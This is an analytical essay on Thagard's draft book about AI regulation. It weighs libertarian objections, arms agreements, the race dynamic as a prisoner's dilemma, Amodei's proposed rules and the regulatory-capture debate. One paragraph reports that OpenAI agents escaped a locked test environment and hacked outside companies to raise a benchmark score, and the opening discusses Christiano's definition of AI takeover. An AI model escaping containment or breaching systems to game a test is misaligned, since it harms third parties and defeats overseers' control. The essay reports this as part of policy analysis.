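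In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke at a November lecture in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". One expert's forecast is weak evidence, but his definition of a takeover is useful. He defines it as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running things as humans do today, with nobody able to stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition requires neither extinction nor slavery. Thagard's comparison in the opening chapter concerns control so total that people survive only as slaves. Thagard could be right about that and still underestimate the risk of the takeover Christiano describes.

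## What he asks of governments

Thagard sees human decisions as the main protection against disaster, and he wants governments to make many of them. He wrote the 2026 draft partly for national and international legislators, and in the preface he promises them an argument for regulations that are "urgently required" to make AI serve human needs.

As part of his argument, Thagard writes that a few irresponsible leaders of AI companies, driven by greed for power and money, are "blasting full-speed ahead" to build the most powerful models, though many others in the industry know the dangers. In the second chapter, he says the risks of fraud, election tampering and loss of control show the need for regulation, soon after observing that users get around every safeguard the companies build.

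Harm alone doesn't justify a new law. Fraud is already a crime, and a chatbot may make its user lonelier, but that doesn't entitle the state to decide whom he talks to. Someone who wants regulation has to show that existing law misses the harm, and that a new rule would prevent enough of it to justify the loss of freedom. Thagard seems to plan an argument of this kind. According to the table of contents, his chapter on regulation justifies the state, then regulations in general, and then argues that AI requires them, before turning to proposed regulations and policy recommendations. His specific proposals aren't available yet.

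### The libertarian and the socialist

Thagard thinks the legitimacy of any limit on AI depends on the proper role of government, whereas much writing on AI policy takes the authority of legislatures for granted. He writes that a libertarian could insist that governments have no right to interfere with what people and companies want to do with AI models, while a socialist could insist that governments have full control over how AI is developed and applied. His call for regulation puts him somewhere between these positions, though the public chapters don't show where.

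Most libertarians accept laws against force and fraud, so a stronger version of their objection applies only to rules that restrict people before they have harmed anyone. They can argue that training a model is arithmetic on a company's own computers, and that if a criminal uses the model to rob a pensioner, the state can prosecute the criminal. On this view, a licensing system treats every developer as a suspect and gives control of the technology to officials who may abuse it themselves.

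David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, adds practical objections. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports an August argument between Sacks and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Sacks compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the American office that licenses drivers. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not accept the same constraints. He also called advanced AI "too powerful to centralize".

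That last objection is awkward for Thagard because he lists evil leaders in government among the dangers of AI and fears that states will automate war. An agency strong enough to stop a reckless company might also be strong enough to reserve the best AI for the government. His fear is an even stronger argument against the socialist pole, where the state would control the models as well as the weapons.

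Thagard doesn't answer the libertarian in the public chapters, but his list of dangers suggests a reply. Punishment after the fact works when there is a culprit to punish and a victim to compensate. It is useless after a nuclear war and comes too late for voters after a stolen election, so rules have to prevent such harms. This reply justifies rules against severe and irreversible harms, but it gives little support to rules on companion programs or lay-offs.

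Kahn answers Sacks's practical points. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they face more regulation than AI companies do under federal law. China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling data and identifying AI-generated content. The restaurants show that regulation and competition can coexist, but they are a poor guide to how well AI inspection would work, because a health inspector knows what a dirty kitchen looks like, while METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a more dangerous model.

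### Weapons

Rules for companies do little about automated war, because the customers for military AI are governments. Thagard writes that preventing a global conflagration requires international agreements, perhaps through the United Nations, to establish "practices and discussions" that limit the military uses of AI. The wording is modest, and he doesn't call for a ban on autonomous weapons in the public chapters.

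Such agreements would be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a model that recommends targets is software, and an army could install it the day after inspectors leave. Rivals might find it easier to agree on how to behave in a crisis, for instance by keeping a line open to check whether an alert is real. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes steps by the White House to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. If the hotline covered military systems, it could reduce the danger of miscalculation without inspections, and the two countries could run it without the United Nations.

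A dispute in 2026 complicates Thagard's picture of greedy companies and protective governments, because a government tried to remove a company's limits on the use of its AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow the use of its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own employers to resist similar pressure. The case still supports Thagard's call for agreements, since one company's refusal achieves little if a rival takes the contract, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to do so. However, the governments that would have to sign these agreements want the weapons.

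### Votes for machines

Thagard thinks governments need to deal with misinformation now. He treats rights and votes for AI as a remote question that might arise if a model one day had consciousness, emotions and moral reasoning. Giving models the vote would be a problem because a model can easily copy itself, which would allow an unlimited number of voters.

The copying problem is a reason to treat voting separately from other rights. If a conscious machine deserved protection from cruelty, its copies would deserve it too, and protecting them would not weaken anyone else's protection. But a vote is a share of a fixed amount of power, so each new copy that could vote would reduce everyone else's share. A government could therefore protect such machines and still refuse them the vote.

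### From a pause to a brake

Many AI experts signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the pause never happened. Thagard names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that kept racing to build stronger models. He uses the episode to argue that AI needs ethical examination, but doesn't say whether he thinks a pause would have been wise.

Greed may explain some of that race, but a company without greedy leaders would have had much the same reason to continue. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race, with invented scores for the results. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 instead of 3, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

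A law that penalizes racing can change the outcome. With a penalty of 2, a company that races gets 2 instead of 4 if its rival slows down, and −1 instead of 1 if its rival races. Slowing down is now the better choice in both cases. This argument for regulation is stronger than one based on greed, because it holds even if every chief executive means well. However, the penalty works only on companies the law can reach, and countries face the same dilemma with each other.

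AI workers made a similar diagnosis in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives and asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for coordinating do not exist yet (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Amodei signed, and OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

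A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own training. So a company can pause for a while without a law requiring it, at least after a serious failure of control.

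Other campaigners want much more than a brake. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an October 2025 letter, with more than 50,000 signatories, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. In the public chapters, Thagard asks for neither a pause nor a prohibition. His general position is compatible with the employees' request, but he doesn't say when a government should use the brake.

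### Amodei's outline

Amodei's November essay starts from a premise that Thagard shares. Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He outlines legislation based on five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
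- They would also have to submit to testing and audits.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement.
- Government and industry would pace the development of the most advanced models.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give some of the details. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

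Both men want binding law, and the record of voluntary promises supports them. On 29 September, the leading companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. By early December, VandeHei and Allen saw no new laws and no real enforcement. They also report that Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, they report, backs a global pact to keep humans in control. Thagard could accept the aim of both proposals, since he wants people to remain "shepherds rather than sheep".

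Amodei's principles apply more directly to loss of control than to the everyday harms that worry Thagard. Evaluators inside Anthropic would not affect a start-up selling AI girlfriends. Rules for the most advanced models would also not cover the small downloadable model that Hackenburg and colleagues made as persuasive as a much larger one. Anthropic's June proposals come closer to Thagard's concern about work. They include wage insurance and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These would replace some lost income, but Thagard also counts the loss of competence in his needs test.

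Thagard finished the draft in January, before any of these proposals appeared. In its public chapters, he doesn't say who should test models, how powerful a model must be before special rules apply, or when a government may stop a company from training one. Legislators would have to settle all these questions before writing a law.

### Who writes the rules

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and small ones can't. Suppose compliance costs 10 million dollars a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at 65 billion dollars a year in August, so it would pay about 0.015 percent of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of 20 million dollars would pay half of its revenue. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture'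 by the AI giants*, goes further and argues that big business doesn't need to capture the regulations because it created them.

In the August exchange, Kahn reports, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has favored exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. These exemptions largely address the objection about cost, but small models can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download and alter them. Legislators could cover more of these models by basing the rules on what a model can do instead of on the size of its maker, but some small companies would then have to pay for tests.

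Thagard and Sacks both distrust the motives of AI executives, but Thagard wants governments to restrain the companies, while Sacks, as CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports, leaves safety to the developers and says that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". If greed drives some of these executives, that is a reason not to let them police themselves, and also a reason to check any rules they propose for hidden advantages. Thagard could accept such checks without giving up his case for regulation.
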